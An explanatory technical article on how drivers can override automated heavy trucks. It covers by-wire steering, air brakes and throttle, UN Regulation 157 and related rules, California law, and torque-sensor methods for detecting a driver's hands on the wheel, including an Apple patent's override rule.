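# Manual override in automated heavy trucks: how by-wire steering, brakes and throttle yield to a driver

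## What is drive-by-wire in a heavy truck, and what does manual authority mean?

Drive-by-wire is the control of a vehicle's steering, brakes or drive torque by electronic command. In heavy trucks, the term covers designs that still have a steel shaft or an air line between the driver's controls and the wheels, as well as designs that connect them only by wires. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while active, moves the truck through these commands. Many automated trucks still have a driver's seat, a steering wheel and pedals, and the person in the seat may use the wheel or pedals while the ADS is driving. Manual authority is that person's power to change the truck's motion by doing so.

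How much manual authority a driver has depends first on what physically connects each control to the road, which differs for the steering wheel, the brake pedal and the accelerator.

### The steering path

On a conventional truck, a shaft runs from the steering wheel down to the steering gear, a gearbox on the frame. The gear converts the shaft's rotation into the fore-and-aft swing of a lever called the Pitman arm, as Hart (2019) explains in a technical column for truck operators. The coach builder Prevost lists the remaining links for a beam front axle as a drag link, a steering arm and a tie rod, which makes the two front wheels turn together.

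Few people could steer a loaded truck at low speed by muscle alone, so the steering gear has hydraulic assistance. Turning the shaft moves a piston inside the gear through a screw thread. It also opens a valve that lets oil from the pump push the piston in the same direction, at 1,800 to 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi). If the oil pressure fails, the thread still moves the piston, so the driver can steer, but with much more effort. TRW, a maker of steering gears, lists this manual capability as a design feature.

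An ADS can steer through an electric motor on the steering gear, which trucks with driver assistance already have. Park (2019), in *Test Drive*, reported on a Freightliner Cascadia with a Bosch servo motor in its steering gear. A windscreen camera tracked the lane markings, and the onboard electronics made the motor apply small amounts of torque to keep the truck between them. Because the steering shaft was intact, the steering wheel moved as well, and Park felt a slight tug when the motor came on. A driver who grips such a wheel pushes against the motor through the shaft, and a torque sensor can measure the force.

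### The brake path

Truck brakes run on compressed air. The Westinghouse Air Brake Company scaled the technology down from railway brakes in the early twentieth century, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Will Air Brakes Fade Away?* (2021). Air's main advantage is that it stores energy. A driver's leg cannot supply the force needed to stop a loaded truck, so the pedal only meters out pressure that a compressor has already built up in tanks. California DMV's *Commercial Driver Handbook* gives a typical tank pressure of 100 to 125 psi, and the tanks hold enough air for several brake applications if the compressor stops. If there is a small leak, the compressor can replace the lost air from the atmosphere. Air also makes it easy to connect and disconnect a trailer, because there is no hydraulic line to bleed afterwards.

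The foot valve sits under the brake pedal and sends out air in proportion to pedal travel. On a long vehicle, this air would take too long to fill the rear brakes by itself, so it serves as a signal that opens a relay valve close to the wheels. The relay valve has its own supply from the tanks, and that air flows into the brake chamber, a round housing with a flexible diaphragm and a pushrod. At 100 psi, a 30-square-inch diaphragm pushes the rod with 3,000 pounds of force. On the most common type of brake, the rod turns an S-shaped cam, which forces the brake shoes against the inside of the drum. When the driver releases the pedal, the signal air escapes at the foot valve and the chamber air escapes at the relay valve, as the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *T-75 Off-Highway System, Single Unit* describes.

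Most heavy trucks have two of these air circuits, and the foot valve is two valves under one pedal. In the basic arrangement, one valve feeds the rear brakes and the other feeds the front, each from its own tank, so a burst line in one circuit leaves the other working.

Parking needs a different device because air eventually leaks. A spring brake contains a powerful spring that air pressure holds back while the truck is in use. Pulling the parking knob in the cab lets the air out, and the spring applies the brake. A leak that empties the whole system has the same effect. According to the California handbook, the springs fully apply the brakes when pressure falls to between 20 and 45 psi, and drivers should stop as soon as the low-pressure warning comes on, at 55 psi or above, while they can still control the brakes. A truck that has lost all its air therefore stops, and neither a driver nor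 an ADS can release the springs from the cab until somebody restores the pressure.

Losing one air circuit is less serious than losing both. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *A Simple Dual Circuit Air System* describes a layout in which both circuits supply the spring brakes through a select-high valve. The valve passes on the higher of the two pressures, so one healthy circuit keeps the spring brakes released. Some trucks also have a modulator valve. If the rear circuit has failed and the driver presses the pedal, the modulator releases spring-brake air to match the pedal pressure, so the springs brake the drive axle harder as the driver presses harder. The driver therefore keeps some control over braking at that axle without its normal air supply.

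An electronic braking system (EBS) lets an ADS apply the brakes without a foot on the pedal. Compressed air still applies the braking force, but an electronic control unit (ECU), a small embedded computer, sets the pressure at each axle through electrically operated valves. The ECU can take braking requests from a sensor at the pedal or from the ADS. Richard Beyer of the brake maker Bendix told Heavy Duty Trucking in 2021 that EBS had been standard in Europe for more than 20 years, while North American trucks had kept pneumatic control and added anti-lock and stability functions to it. An electrical signal also reaches the rear axle sooner than a pulse of air. Haldex, another supplier with a commercial interest in EBS, reported stopping distances up to 25% shorter in some tests.

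### The accelerator path

On a modern truck, the accelerator pedal has no mechanical or pneumatic connection to the engine or motor. A sensor measures the pedal's position and sends it to an electronic control unit (ECU). In a diesel truck, the engine controller uses that reading to set the amount of fuel injected. In an electric truck, the motor controller uses it to set the current supplied to the motor. The resulting torque passes through the driveline to the drive wheels.

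The ADS sends another torque or speed request over the truck's data network, as adaptive cruise control has done for years. The system on Park's Cascadia could slow the truck from cruising speed to a standstill and pull away again if the stop lasted no more than a couple of seconds.

A driver can physically overpower the motor at the steering wheel, but there is nothing to overpower at the accelerator. The pedal and the ADS each send a number, and a software rule determines which one takes effect. Engineers call this kind of rule arbitration, whether it is written in software or built into the shape of a valve.

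In electric trucks, the accelerator and brake pedals can both control the drive motor, which can also slow the vehicle and charge the battery. A single braking request may use both the motor and the brake shoes.

### Three layouts

What remains when the electronics fail is the most useful way to sort by-wire designs.

The mildest form adds a motor to an intact mechanical link, as on the Cascadia. If the motor fails, the driver can still turn the wheels through the shaft. Hart expected truck makers to replace the hydraulics with an electric system, which would save 3.5 to 8 kilowatts of engine power. Such a truck would still belong in this group if it kept the shaft, but a power failure would leave the driver steering without assistance.

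In another layout, the normal command is electronic, with a mechanical or pneumatic path in reserve. EBS is the usual example. If the electronics fail, air from the foot valve can still work the brakes. This reserve path is slower and cruder than the electronic control and, more fundamentally, needs somebody to press the pedal. Alex Augoustidis of Bendix told Heavy Duty Trucking that an electronic system on top of two pneumatic circuits has enough redundancy for today's driver assistance because the driver is the backup. More automated trucks would need redundant power, braking and steering.

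The remaining layout has electronic control and no such reserve. The accelerator already works this way, which is tolerable because a truck that loses drive torque can coast to the roadside. Losing steering or brakes is more dangerous, so a truck without a steering shaft, or with electric actuators in place of air chambers, must be fail-operational, meaning able to keep steering or braking after any single fault. That requires a second power supply and a second set of electronics. This layout also changes manual authority, because the driver's wheel and pedals are only sensors, and the driver depends on the same kind of equipment as the ADS does.

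### Which automation levels assume a driver

Whether a truck has a human backup depends on its level of automation. The engineering society SAE International defines six levels in *J3016* (2021). At Levels 0 to 2 a human is driving the whole time, even if the truck is steering and holding its speed by itself. At Level 3 an ADS performs the entire driving task, but a "fallback-ready user" must take over when the system asks or when something on the vehicle has evidently broken. At Levels 4 and 5 the ADS handles its own failures, bringing the truck to a safe stop if necessary, and anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger. Level 4 works only under set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, while Level 5 has no such limits.

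A system up to Level 3 disengages immediately when the user requests it, while a Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), which applies to vehicles above 10,000 pounds, states that an automation level describes the function in use at the moment rather than the vehicle. A truck could run at Level 4 on the motorway and at Level 2 after the exit, and the person behind the wheel would go from passenger to driver.

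### Override, deactivation and the transition demand

Legal texts distinguish several meanings of "taking over". The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping in cars and trucks at up to 130 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It defines an override as a driver's input to a control that has priority over the system while the system is still active. Deactivation means that the system switches off and the driver does all of the driving. A transition demand is the system's request that the driver take over.

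Suppose a truck is travelling under such a system at 80 km/h, and the driver has her hands in her lap. She sees traffic bunching ahead and brakes harder than the ADS is braking. The truck slows at her rate while the ADS keeps steering, so she has overridden its braking without deactivating any part of the system.

Her braking also triggers a transition demand, with a warning to take the wheel. She lifts her foot, looks at the road and takes hold of the wheel without turning it, and the ADS switches off because her grip counts as a response to the demand. Without a demand running, the same grip would have left the ADS active. If she had ignored the warning, the ADS would have kept driving for at least ten seconds, barring a severe failure, and then begun a minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop it makes when no driver takes over. If she had started by steering firmly out of the lane, she would have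 overridden and deactivated the ADS at the same time.

Not all steering systems behave in that last way. Park deliberately pushed the Cascadia partly out of its lane and found the motor easy to overpower. When he eased off, the truck steered itself gently back. He had overridden the system without deactivating it, though it was Level 2, so he was the driver throughout. With such a system, a driver who swerves around an obstacle and then relaxes may find the truck returning to its old line. In tighter bends, the Cascadia's system sometimes stopped steering without being overridden, and Park noticed only a slackening in the wheel and a lane departure warning.

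The wording of Regulation 157 is still under revision. Its introduction says the driver can always "override" the system, and in May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing that word to "deactivate" (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). A broader draft regulation on automated driving systems covers goods vehicles of every weight class (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026) but is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the participating parties object.

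### Deliberate and accidental input

The designer of a truck's override must use forces, pedal positions and durations to distinguish a driver's deliberate input from an accidental one. A knee can knock the steering wheel, and a driver reaching for a bottle can lean on it. If a light touch is enough to switch off the ADS, a driver who is looking away may be given control at motorway speed. But if switching it off takes a hard pull, a driver who has seen a real danger must first overcome the force of the steering motor.

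For lane keeping, UN rules require the driver's steering input to pass a threshold of specified force and duration before it overrides the system. The threshold must be high enough to prevent unintentional override, and it must vary with signs of the driver's attention. For emergency steering, a different function, UN Regulation 79 limits the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons at the steering control, about the weight of five kilograms.

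Waiting to confirm that the driver meant to push the wheel also has a drawback, because a truck at 80 km/h travels 11 metres during a half-second wait.

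## What do the rules require when a driver steers, brakes or accelerates?

Under UN Regulation 157, steering must override the ADS once the driver turns the wheel with enough force for long enough. Braking must override it when the driver brakes harder than the ADS. The manufacturer may choose whether pressing the accelerator also overrides it. Pressing either pedal does not switch the ADS off unless the driver is also holding the wheel or takes hold of it afterwards.

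### The text in force for heavy trucks

These provisions belong to the 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023. The United Nations text covers passenger vehicles (category M) and goods vehicles (category N), including the heaviest goods class, N3, which starts at 12 tonnes. The override paragraphs do not distinguish by weight, so a loaded articulated truck must meet the same conditions as a small car.

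Four smaller amendments, called supplements, have followed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries, they cover data recording, cross-references, electromagnetic interference, lane changes and the status of the system after an engine start. The summaries list no change to the override paragraphs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the fourth supplement restricts heavy vehicles' automated lane changes to roads where the target lane has a speed limit for every category of vehicle. A motorway with no limit for cars would not qualify, presumably because a car could come up behind a slow truck too fast for the ADS to handle.

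In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction's promise to drivers and deleting an outdated reference to a 60 km/h maximum speed. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under consideration for Supplement 6. In September the responsible working party sent a further package, Supplement 7, for a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, that package covers safety management and approvals across several countries. Neither record shows that the word change was adopted, so "override" is the last confirmed wording.

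The outcome has little effect because the binding conditions are in the numbered paragraphs, and GlobalAutoRegs lists no change to the override paragraphs in the British proposal. Both words are also too strong, because the ADS may suppress an override in some circumstances and delay deactivation in others.

### Steering

The steering threshold consists of a force and a duration, but the regulation sets no value for either. The manufacturer chooses both values and justifies them to the technical service, the body that examines the vehicle for the approval authority. The force and duration needed to override the steering can therefore be quite different in two approved trucks.

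The threshold also has to vary with the driver's attention at the moment of the push. Under the United Nations criteria, a driver counts as attentive when at least one of these is true:

- the driver's gaze is mainly on the road ahead
- the driver is looking at the rear-view mirrors
- the driver's head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task

A manufacturer may use other criteria if it can show that they are equally safe. The text does not state whether the threshold should be higher or lower when the driver is attentive, but its purpose is to prevent unintentional override, which suggests a lower one. A driver who checks a mirror and then pushes the wheel towards the next lane almost certainly means to steer, whereas one who brushes the wheel while reading a screen probably does not.

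If the driver is holding the wheel, a successful steering override switches off the entire ADS, including its control of speed. A driver who swerves around debris must therefore also control the brakes and accelerator from that moment. Read literally, the text would let a driver briefly override the steering by pushing the wheel hard enough with a knee, but this would not switch off the ADS because the driver would not be holding the wheel.

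### Braking

The regulation requires the driver's braking to override the ADS when the driver presses the pedal hard enough to slow the truck more sharply than the ADS is slowing it. If the ADS is slowing the truck at 2 m/s² and the driver presses hard enough for 3 m/s², the driver's input must prevail. If the driver presses only hard enough for 1 m/s², the regulation does not require an override. The driver also has priority when holding the truck at a standstill with any of its brakes, so the ADS may not pull away.

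The braking paragraph sets no minimum time that a driver must brake harder than the ADS before the input counts, whereas steering input must last for a minimum period.

Any press on the brake or accelerator that is too firm to be accidental must immediately start a transition demand. This threshold is separate and does not depend on what the ADS is doing, so the driver who asked for 1 m/s² in the example may start a transition demand without changing the truck's motion. Switching on the direction indicator also starts one, again subject to a threshold against accidental contact.

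During the transition demand the ADS may slow the truck. Within four seconds the warning must intensify and, if the truck is moving, include a signal the driver can feel, such as vibration or a jerk of the brakes. If the driver does not respond, the ADS begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate a truck travelling at 80 km/h would stop in about 62 metres. A light press of the brake can therefore lead to the truck stopping on a motorway if the driver ignores every warning that follows. After this manoeuvre the driver cannot turn the ADS back on until the next engine start.

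### Accelerating

The accelerator rule uses "may" instead of "shall", so a manufacturer can either let the pedal raise the truck's speed while the ADS is active or have the ADS disregard the pedal. In both designs, a firm press must start a transition demand.

If the pedal does override, the United Nations text requires that the driver's input not cause the ADS to break the regulation's other requirements. Those include keeping a minimum distance from the vehicle in front and avoiding foreseeable, preventable collisions. If a truck is following a van at the minimum distance and the driver presses the accelerator, the ADS cannot simply pass the request on to the engine, because the gap would become too short. The driver would have to take over the driving before closing the gap.

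The regulation does not explain why it treats the two pedals differently, but it is probably because extra braking usually reduces the energy of a collision and extra speed increases it. The rule still has risks for both pedals, since sudden braking can endanger the traffic behind and a driver sometimes needs to accelerate out of danger.

### Why pedal deactivation requires a hand on the wheel

Switching off the ADS ends both its steering and its speed control. If pressing the brake alone could switch it off, a driver who braked with her hands off the wheel would leave the truck with nobody steering.

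When the ADS switches off, the regulation also forbids it from handing over automatically to another function that continuously steers or controls speed, such as ordinary lane keeping. The manufacturer may provide only a corrective steering function that fades out while the driver gets used to steering. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on, but they do not keep a truck in its lane.

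A truck 2.55 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has just under half a metre to spare on each side. If it is travelling at 80 km/h and pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, it has roughly a second, or a little over, before it reaches the line.

Under the regulation, harder braking by the driver takes effect at once, but the ADS keeps steering until she is holding the wheel. If she takes hold of it only in response to the transition demand, the ADS must confirm that she is attentive before it stops steering.

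The dedicated off switch must also have protection against accidental use, for example by needing a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The manufacturer must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when using the switch, perhaps by putting it on the wheel. Apart from special provisions for emergencies and severe failures, these are the only ways driver input may deactivate the system.

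Regulators are already arguing about the hand-on-wheel condition in Regulation 185, the broader regulation on automated driving systems (ADS). The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the driver need only be in a physical position to operate the controls. Under the same proposal, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the ADS would reduce its control gradually during a handover and could retake full control if the driver was not controlling the vehicle safely. The end of automated driving would then be gradual and reversible, whereas Regulation 157 treats deactivation as a single event.

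Manufacturers may be able to choose between the two regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed fifth supplement would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if the system already had approval under the new regulation.

### When the ADS may resist the driver

The main exception covers steering, braking and acceleration. If the ADS detects an imminent collision risk caused by the driver's own input, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input. For example, if a driver steers towards a lane where a car is travelling alongside the trailer, hidden from the mirrors, the ADS could hold the truck in its lane even though the driver's force on the wheel would normally override it. Suppressed input does not switch the ADS off.

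Two conditions keep the exception fairly narrow. The driver's input must cause the risk, so the ADS cannot suppress steering merely because the traffic is dangerous. The risk must also be imminent, which the United Nations text defines as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. That is close to the hardest braking a loaded truck can achieve, so its ADS has little room to make up for a mistake by braking later. Designers may therefore be more tempted to suppress the driver's input early, but the rules still do not allow it.

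If the ADS is already carrying out an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking at more than 5 m/s², a different provision lets it delay its deactivation until the danger has passed. This provision does not mention override. If the truck is braking hard for a queue and the driver steers towards the hard shoulder, her steering can still prevail while the ADS stays active and keeps braking. The ADS could block her steering only under the exception for a collision risk that she herself causes.

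The rules are looser for severe failures, such as a loss of power supply, a failure of the braking system or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. In these cases, the manufacturer may use "different strategies" for both override and deactivation, provided that it declares them and the technical service checks that they allow a safe handover. A driver therefore cannot assume that the wheel will respond to the usual force just after a tyre bursts, when she is especially likely to grab it.

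### The 50-newton limit

Regulation 157 lets the manufacturer decide how much steering force a driver needs to override the system. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) limits that force to 50 newtons for less automated functions. These include emergency steering, which briefly steers the vehicle to avoid a collision, and assisted lane changes that the driver starts with the direction indicator.

The limit matters in a truck because heavy vehicles are allowed up to ten seconds to complete an assisted lane change, against five for cars and light vans. A driver who notices a motorcycle halfway through a lane change must be able to stop the manoeuvre by hand.

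A steering motor and its sensor work in torque, so engineers have to convert the limit. Torque is force multiplied by the distance from the centre of rotation:

50 N × 0.225 m = 11.25 N·m

If a truck's steering wheel has a radius of 0.225 metres and the driver pushes along the rim, the 50-newton limit equals a torque of about 11 newton-metres. On a car's wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, it equals 9.5 newton-metres, so a truck's steering system can resist with nearly a fifth more torque and still comply. A driver who pushes halfway along a spoke has half the leverage and would need 100 newtons to overcome the same resistance.

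For approval, the manufacturer must document how it keeps the overriding force within the limit, and the vehicle must pass the relevant track tests in Annex 8 of the regulation. In the lane-keeping override test, a driver steers out of the lane against the system while instruments record the force at the steering wheel.

An early draft of these rules required designers to suppress "excessive intervention of steering control" so that the driver could still steer, but it set no numerical threshold. OICA, the carmakers' international organisation, asked for objective thresholds instead, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, had people try a 50-newton override force on a test bench. All the participants agreed they could handle it easily and that it suited every category of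 corrective, automatic and emergency steering, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study*.

That is reasonable evidence that 50 newtons is within people's strength, but weaker evidence about an emergency. A participant at a bench expects the force and has nothing else to do, while a driver on the road may have one hand on the wheel and half a second to react. The organisations also had a commercial interest in the result, because a higher limit lets their systems steer more firmly.

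The 50-newton limit does not automatically apply to a truck with an ADS. It is a maximum that protects the driver's ability to override. The threshold in Regulation 157 must also be high enough to screen out accidental contact, and the regulation's override paragraphs set no maximum in newtons. The 50-newton limit also does not describe the effort of steering a truck whose power assistance has failed, which can be far greater.

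### Driver assistance and California law

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which at Level 2 can steer and control speed at the same time. These systems support the driver but do not replace her, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Override has a simpler meaning under Regulation 171 because the driver already does all the supervising. Pushing the wheel or pressing the brake corrects an assistant and does not transfer responsibility. For assisted lane changes, United Nations Regulation 79 lets the system stay on standby during an override as long as the driver has priority, and the driver must be able to turn it off at any time with a single action. By contrast, an ADS under Regulation 157 needs a protected switch because a driver who turns it off by accident may not be watching the road.

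The physical difference between a driver using an assistance system and the user of an ADS is shrinking. Some assistance systems can already operate without prompting the driver to keep her hands on the wheel under certain conditions. In May 2026 OICA proposed rules for hands-free driving on some motorway-like roads that are open to cyclists and pedestrians, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The driver would have her hands free, like the user of an ADS, but would still be legally responsible for watching the road and stepping in without a transition demand.

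California's law is much less detailed. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous vehicle to let its operator take control "in multiple manners", including through the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel. The vehicle must also alert the operator that the autonomous technology has disengaged. The statute specifies no forces, durations or tests of attention, and does not require a hand on the wheel.

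The two rules differ most on the accelerator. An ADS that ignored the pedal could comply with Regulation 157 but, on a plain reading, would not comply with California's statute, which names the accelerator as a way to take control. The rules may also conflict on the brake. If "take control" means ending all automation, pressing only the brake would leave the steering unattended, which the UN rule is designed to prevent. If it means controlling the truck's speed, the rules are compatible.

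The statute's definition of an autonomous vehicle has no weight limit. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides which of these vehicles may go on the road, and its regulations long excluded those of 10,001 pounds or more. In April 2025 the department proposed opening its permits to heavy trucks.

### The requirements by control

| Rule | Control | Condition | Required effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 | Steering wheel | Push exceeds a threshold of force and duration that varies with attentiveness | Overrides the steering; also switches off the ADS if the driver is holding the wheel |
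| Regulation 157 | Brake pedal | Driver's input produces more deceleration than the ADS | Overrides speed control; also switches off the ADS if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Regulation 157 | Any brake | Driver holds the truck at a standstill | Overrides speed control |
| Regulation 157 | Accelerator | Driver presses the pedal | May override speed control within the regulation's other requirements; if it does, it also switches off the ADS when the driver is holding the wheel |
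| Regulation 157 | Either pedal or the direction indicator | Input exceeds a threshold against accidental use | Starts a transition demand |
| Regulation 157 | Grip on the wheel | Attentive driver responds to a transition demand or minimal risk manoeuvre | Switches off the ADS |
| Regulation 157 | Off switch | Deliberate action, with the driver in control of the steering | Switches off the ADS |
| Regulation 157 | Wheel or pedals | Driver's input causes an imminent collision risk | ADS may reduce or suppress the input |
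| Regulation 79 | Steering wheel | Emergency steering or an assisted lane change is under way | Driver can override with no more than 50 N, about 11 N·m on a wheel of 0.225 m radius |
| Regulation 171 | Wheel and pedals | Assistance is active | Driver keeps responsibility for the driving task throughout |
| California Vehicle Code | Brake, accelerator or steering wheel | Operator takes control | Vehicle allows it and alerts the operator that the automation has disengaged |

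## How does the truck recognise a driver's hands on the wheel?

A truck can recognise a driver's push on the wheel by measuring the torque in the steering shaft and subtracting the torque the steering system itself produces. If the difference is large enough, and in some cases lasts long enough, the controller treats it as an override. Some vehicles also have a touch sensor in the steering wheel rim, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without meaning to steer.

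### How a torsion bar measures torque

The usual sensor contains a torsion bar, a slim steel rod that connects the upper part of the steering shaft to the lower part. When the driver turns the wheel and the lower part resists, the rod twists slightly. The sensor measures how far one end has turned relative to the other, and the electronics multiply that angle by the rod's stiffness:

torque = stiffness × (angle at the wheel end − angle at the lower end)

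*Haptics based Multi-Level Collaborative Steering Control for Automated Driving*, by Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, gives the rod's stiffness in a car as 162.72 newton-metres (N·m) per radian. At that stiffness, 1 N·m twists the rod by about 0.35 degrees, and 3 N·m by just over one degree.

The rod twists when a driver turns the wheel against a stationary motor, and also when the motor turns the shaft while the driver holds the wheel still. *Human Intervention Detection on a Steering Actuation System in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) points out that the sensor alone cannot isolate the driver's share when both apply torque at once. Trucks have the same difficulty. Infineon's *Fail-operational EPS for 24V commercial vehicles* shows a truck layout in which an electric motor acts directly on the steering wheel's shaft, where sensors also measure the wheel's position and torque.

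### What else affects the reading

The sensor rarely reads zero on a moving vehicle, even when nobody is touching the wheel. One reason is the wheel's inertia, its resistance to being sped up or slowed down. When the motor starts to turn the shaft, the torsion bar has to drag the steering wheel along, which twists the bar.

Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues measured this effect for the steering maker JTEKT in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors* (2020). Their test car steered itself at 20 km/h on smooth asphalt while its steering wheel swung 20 degrees to each side once a second. The disturbances were larger than the driver's torque, so the raw reading no longer showed whether anyone was holding the wheel.

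A rough calculation shows why. Nakade and colleagues give a steering wheel inertia of 0.0355 kg·m². Swinging such a wheel in the same way takes a peak torque of about half a newton-metre:

0.0355 kg·m² × (2π × 1 Hz)² × 0.349 rad ≈ 0.49 N·m

In the JTEKT measurements, by contrast, a hand on the wheel of a parked car produced no more than about 0.2 N·m of torque. The effect is probably stronger in a truck, because inertia rises with the square of the radius. A rim of the same mass would have about 40% more inertia at a truck's radius of 0.225 metres than at a car's 0.19.

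Friction also adds to the reading, and it is greater when the wheel is starting to move than when it is already turning. Shocks from the road add to the reading too. *Rack Force Estimation for Driving on Uneven Road Surfaces* (2020) describes how, in a car, they travel from the tyres through the tie rods, steering rack and column to the wheel. In a truck with a beam axle, they reach the shaft through the drag link and steering gear.

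Some of the torque a driver applies to the wheel is unintentional. When a pothole shakes a wheel the driver is holding, the weight and stiffness of her arms resist the movement. Beving, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *A Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observer for Steer-by-Wire Systems*, distinguish this passive torque from deliberate steering, which drivers perform at frequencies below 2 hertz.

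### The torque balance and the residual

To find the driver's contribution, engineers start from the forces on the steering wheel itself. If torque to the left counts as positive and the wheel is turning left, then:

inertia × acceleration = driver torque + bar torque − friction

Here the bar torque is what the motor side exerts on the wheel through the torsion bar, and the sensor measures it. Rearranging gives:

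bar torque = inertia × acceleration + friction − driver torque

With nobody touching the wheel, the driver torque is zero. What remains is the expected torque, the reading that the system's own motion should produce. The torque residual is the measured torque minus the expected torque:

torque residual = measured torque − expected torque = −driver torque

The residual is therefore the driver's torque with its sign reversed. If the driver pushes to the right while the motor is turning the wheel to the left, the bar transmits more torque to the left, and the reading rises. Moreillon and colleagues use the same balance without the friction term and with the opposite sign for the bar torque.

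The residual is only as accurate as the expected torque. *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering* (Lee and Litkouhi, 2015), a General Motors patent, calculates the expected torque by multiplying the wheel's acceleration, speed and angle by the steering system's inertia, damping and stiffness respectively. The controller can repeat the measurement every 10 milliseconds, for example.

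A calculation based on the wheel's motion can also remove much of the effect of a rough road, because a shock from the tyres accelerates the wheel. JTEKT's estimator does this by combining the torsion bar reading with the angle of the steering motor. With hands off the wheel on cobblestones, its output was much steadier than the raw reading, though it lagged slightly.

Friction is harder to model. In computer simulations by Beving and colleagues, an estimator that included the change in friction as the wheel begins to move was more accurate than one that did not. Its delay was about 14 milliseconds, during which a truck at 80 km/h travels 0.3 metres. They have not tested it in a vehicle.

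### Patent 10,996,673

Apple's *Manual override* (US patent 10,996,673, granted 4 May 2021) describes a complete rule for turning this residual into a decision. The patent covers autonomous vehicles in general and is not evidence that any truck uses the method.

The steering wheel in the patent has its own motor. While the vehicle drives itself, the motor turns the wheel to match the vehicle's path, so that a driver who takes over can see and feel where the vehicle is heading. The controller then works through these steps:

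1. It sets a target position for the steering wheel, the tracking angle, and commands the motor to turn the wheel there.
2. It uses a table or formula to convert the commanded motor torque into the expected sensor reading.
3. It compares the actual reading with the expected one and takes the size of the difference, ignoring the sign.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, it leaves the automation active.
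5. If the difference is above the threshold, it checks whether the driver is pushing against the motor or with it.
6. If the driver is pushing against the motor, it switches to manual mode at once. If the driver is pushing with the motor, it switches only if the push persists, with 0.5 or 1 second as examples in *Manual override* (2021).

The direction check in step 5 follows from the torque balance. If the reading has the expected sign but is larger than expected, the driver is resisting the motor. If it is smaller than expected or has the opposite sign, she is pushing the wheel the way it is already going.

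Suppose the threshold is 3 N·m and the motor is turning the wheel left, with an expected torque of +1.5 N·m. These values are only illustrative, because the patent leaves the threshold to be determined by testing.

| Measured torque | Torque residual | Driver's push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 N·m | +3.5 N·m | About 3.5 N·m against the motor | Manual mode at once |
| −3 N·m | −4.5 N·m | About 4.5 N·m with the motor | Manual mode only if the push persists |
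| +2.5 N·m | +1 N·m | About 1 N·m against the motor | Automation stays active |

The reading of −3 N·m comes from a driver who is turning the wheel to the left faster than the motor is, though the minus sign makes it easy to think she is fighting the motor. The wheel end of the torsion bar gets ahead of the lower end, so the bar twists the other way. Any reading between −1.5 and +4.5 N·m would leave the automation active.

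The table's values for the driver's pushes are approximate because Apple derives the expected torque from the motor command. If the driver stops the wheel from turning, inertia and friction also change, and a fixed table may not account for that.

Apple treats the two directions differently on the grounds that a driver who pulls hard against the motor is evidently trying to change course, while one who pushes with it may only be following the wheel's movement. That is plausible, but a driver can also resist the motor by accident, with a knee wedged against the rim or with heavy, relaxed arms. If either produces a residual above the threshold, the rule triggers a handover to the driver without delay.

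A driver may also have good reason to push the wheel in the direction the motor is already turning it. Suppose the truck is steering left around debris, but not sharply enough, and the driver pushes the wheel further left. If she must hold that push for one second before the controller switches to manual mode, the truck would travel 22 metres at 80 km/h in that time. If the steering has an intact shaft, her push can still turn the road wheels during that second. In a purely electronic system, the road wheels would keep following the automation until the controller switched.

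The rule is also awkward on a straight road, where the expected torque is close to zero. Read literally, it would count a firm push to the left as resistance if the motor was making a tiny correction to the right, but as following if the correction was to the left. A designer would probably need another rule for very small expected torques.

When the driver pushes gently in the same direction as the motor, the controller in the patent can reduce the motor's torque without handing over control. It multiplies the expected torque by a factor between zero and one, which falls as the residual grows. If the factor were 0.6 in the example above, the motor would apply 0.9 N·m instead of 1.5 N·m.

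### The steering-angle test

The patent describes a separate test that compares the steering wheel's actual angle with the tracking angle. If the two differ by more than a threshold in either direction for a set time, such as half a second, the controller switches to manual mode.

For example, suppose the angle threshold is 5 degrees and the motor is trying to hold the wheel 10 degrees to the left. If the driver holds it at 3 degrees to the left, the difference is 7 degrees, and she gets control after half a second. If she holds it at 8 degrees, the difference is only 2 degrees, and the automation keeps steering.

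This test can detect a slow, steady takeover in which the driver's torque stays below the threshold. It may miss a firm pull if the motor is strong enough to hold the wheel near the tracking angle.

Researchers who time takeovers often use a much smaller angle. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), they generally count 2 degrees of steering wheel movement, or 10% of brake pedal travel, as the driver's first conscious input. These thresholds work for measuring reaction time after a warning, but 2 degrees could be too sensitive for ending automation without one, since a bump might move the wheel that far.

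### Threshold, filtering and hold time

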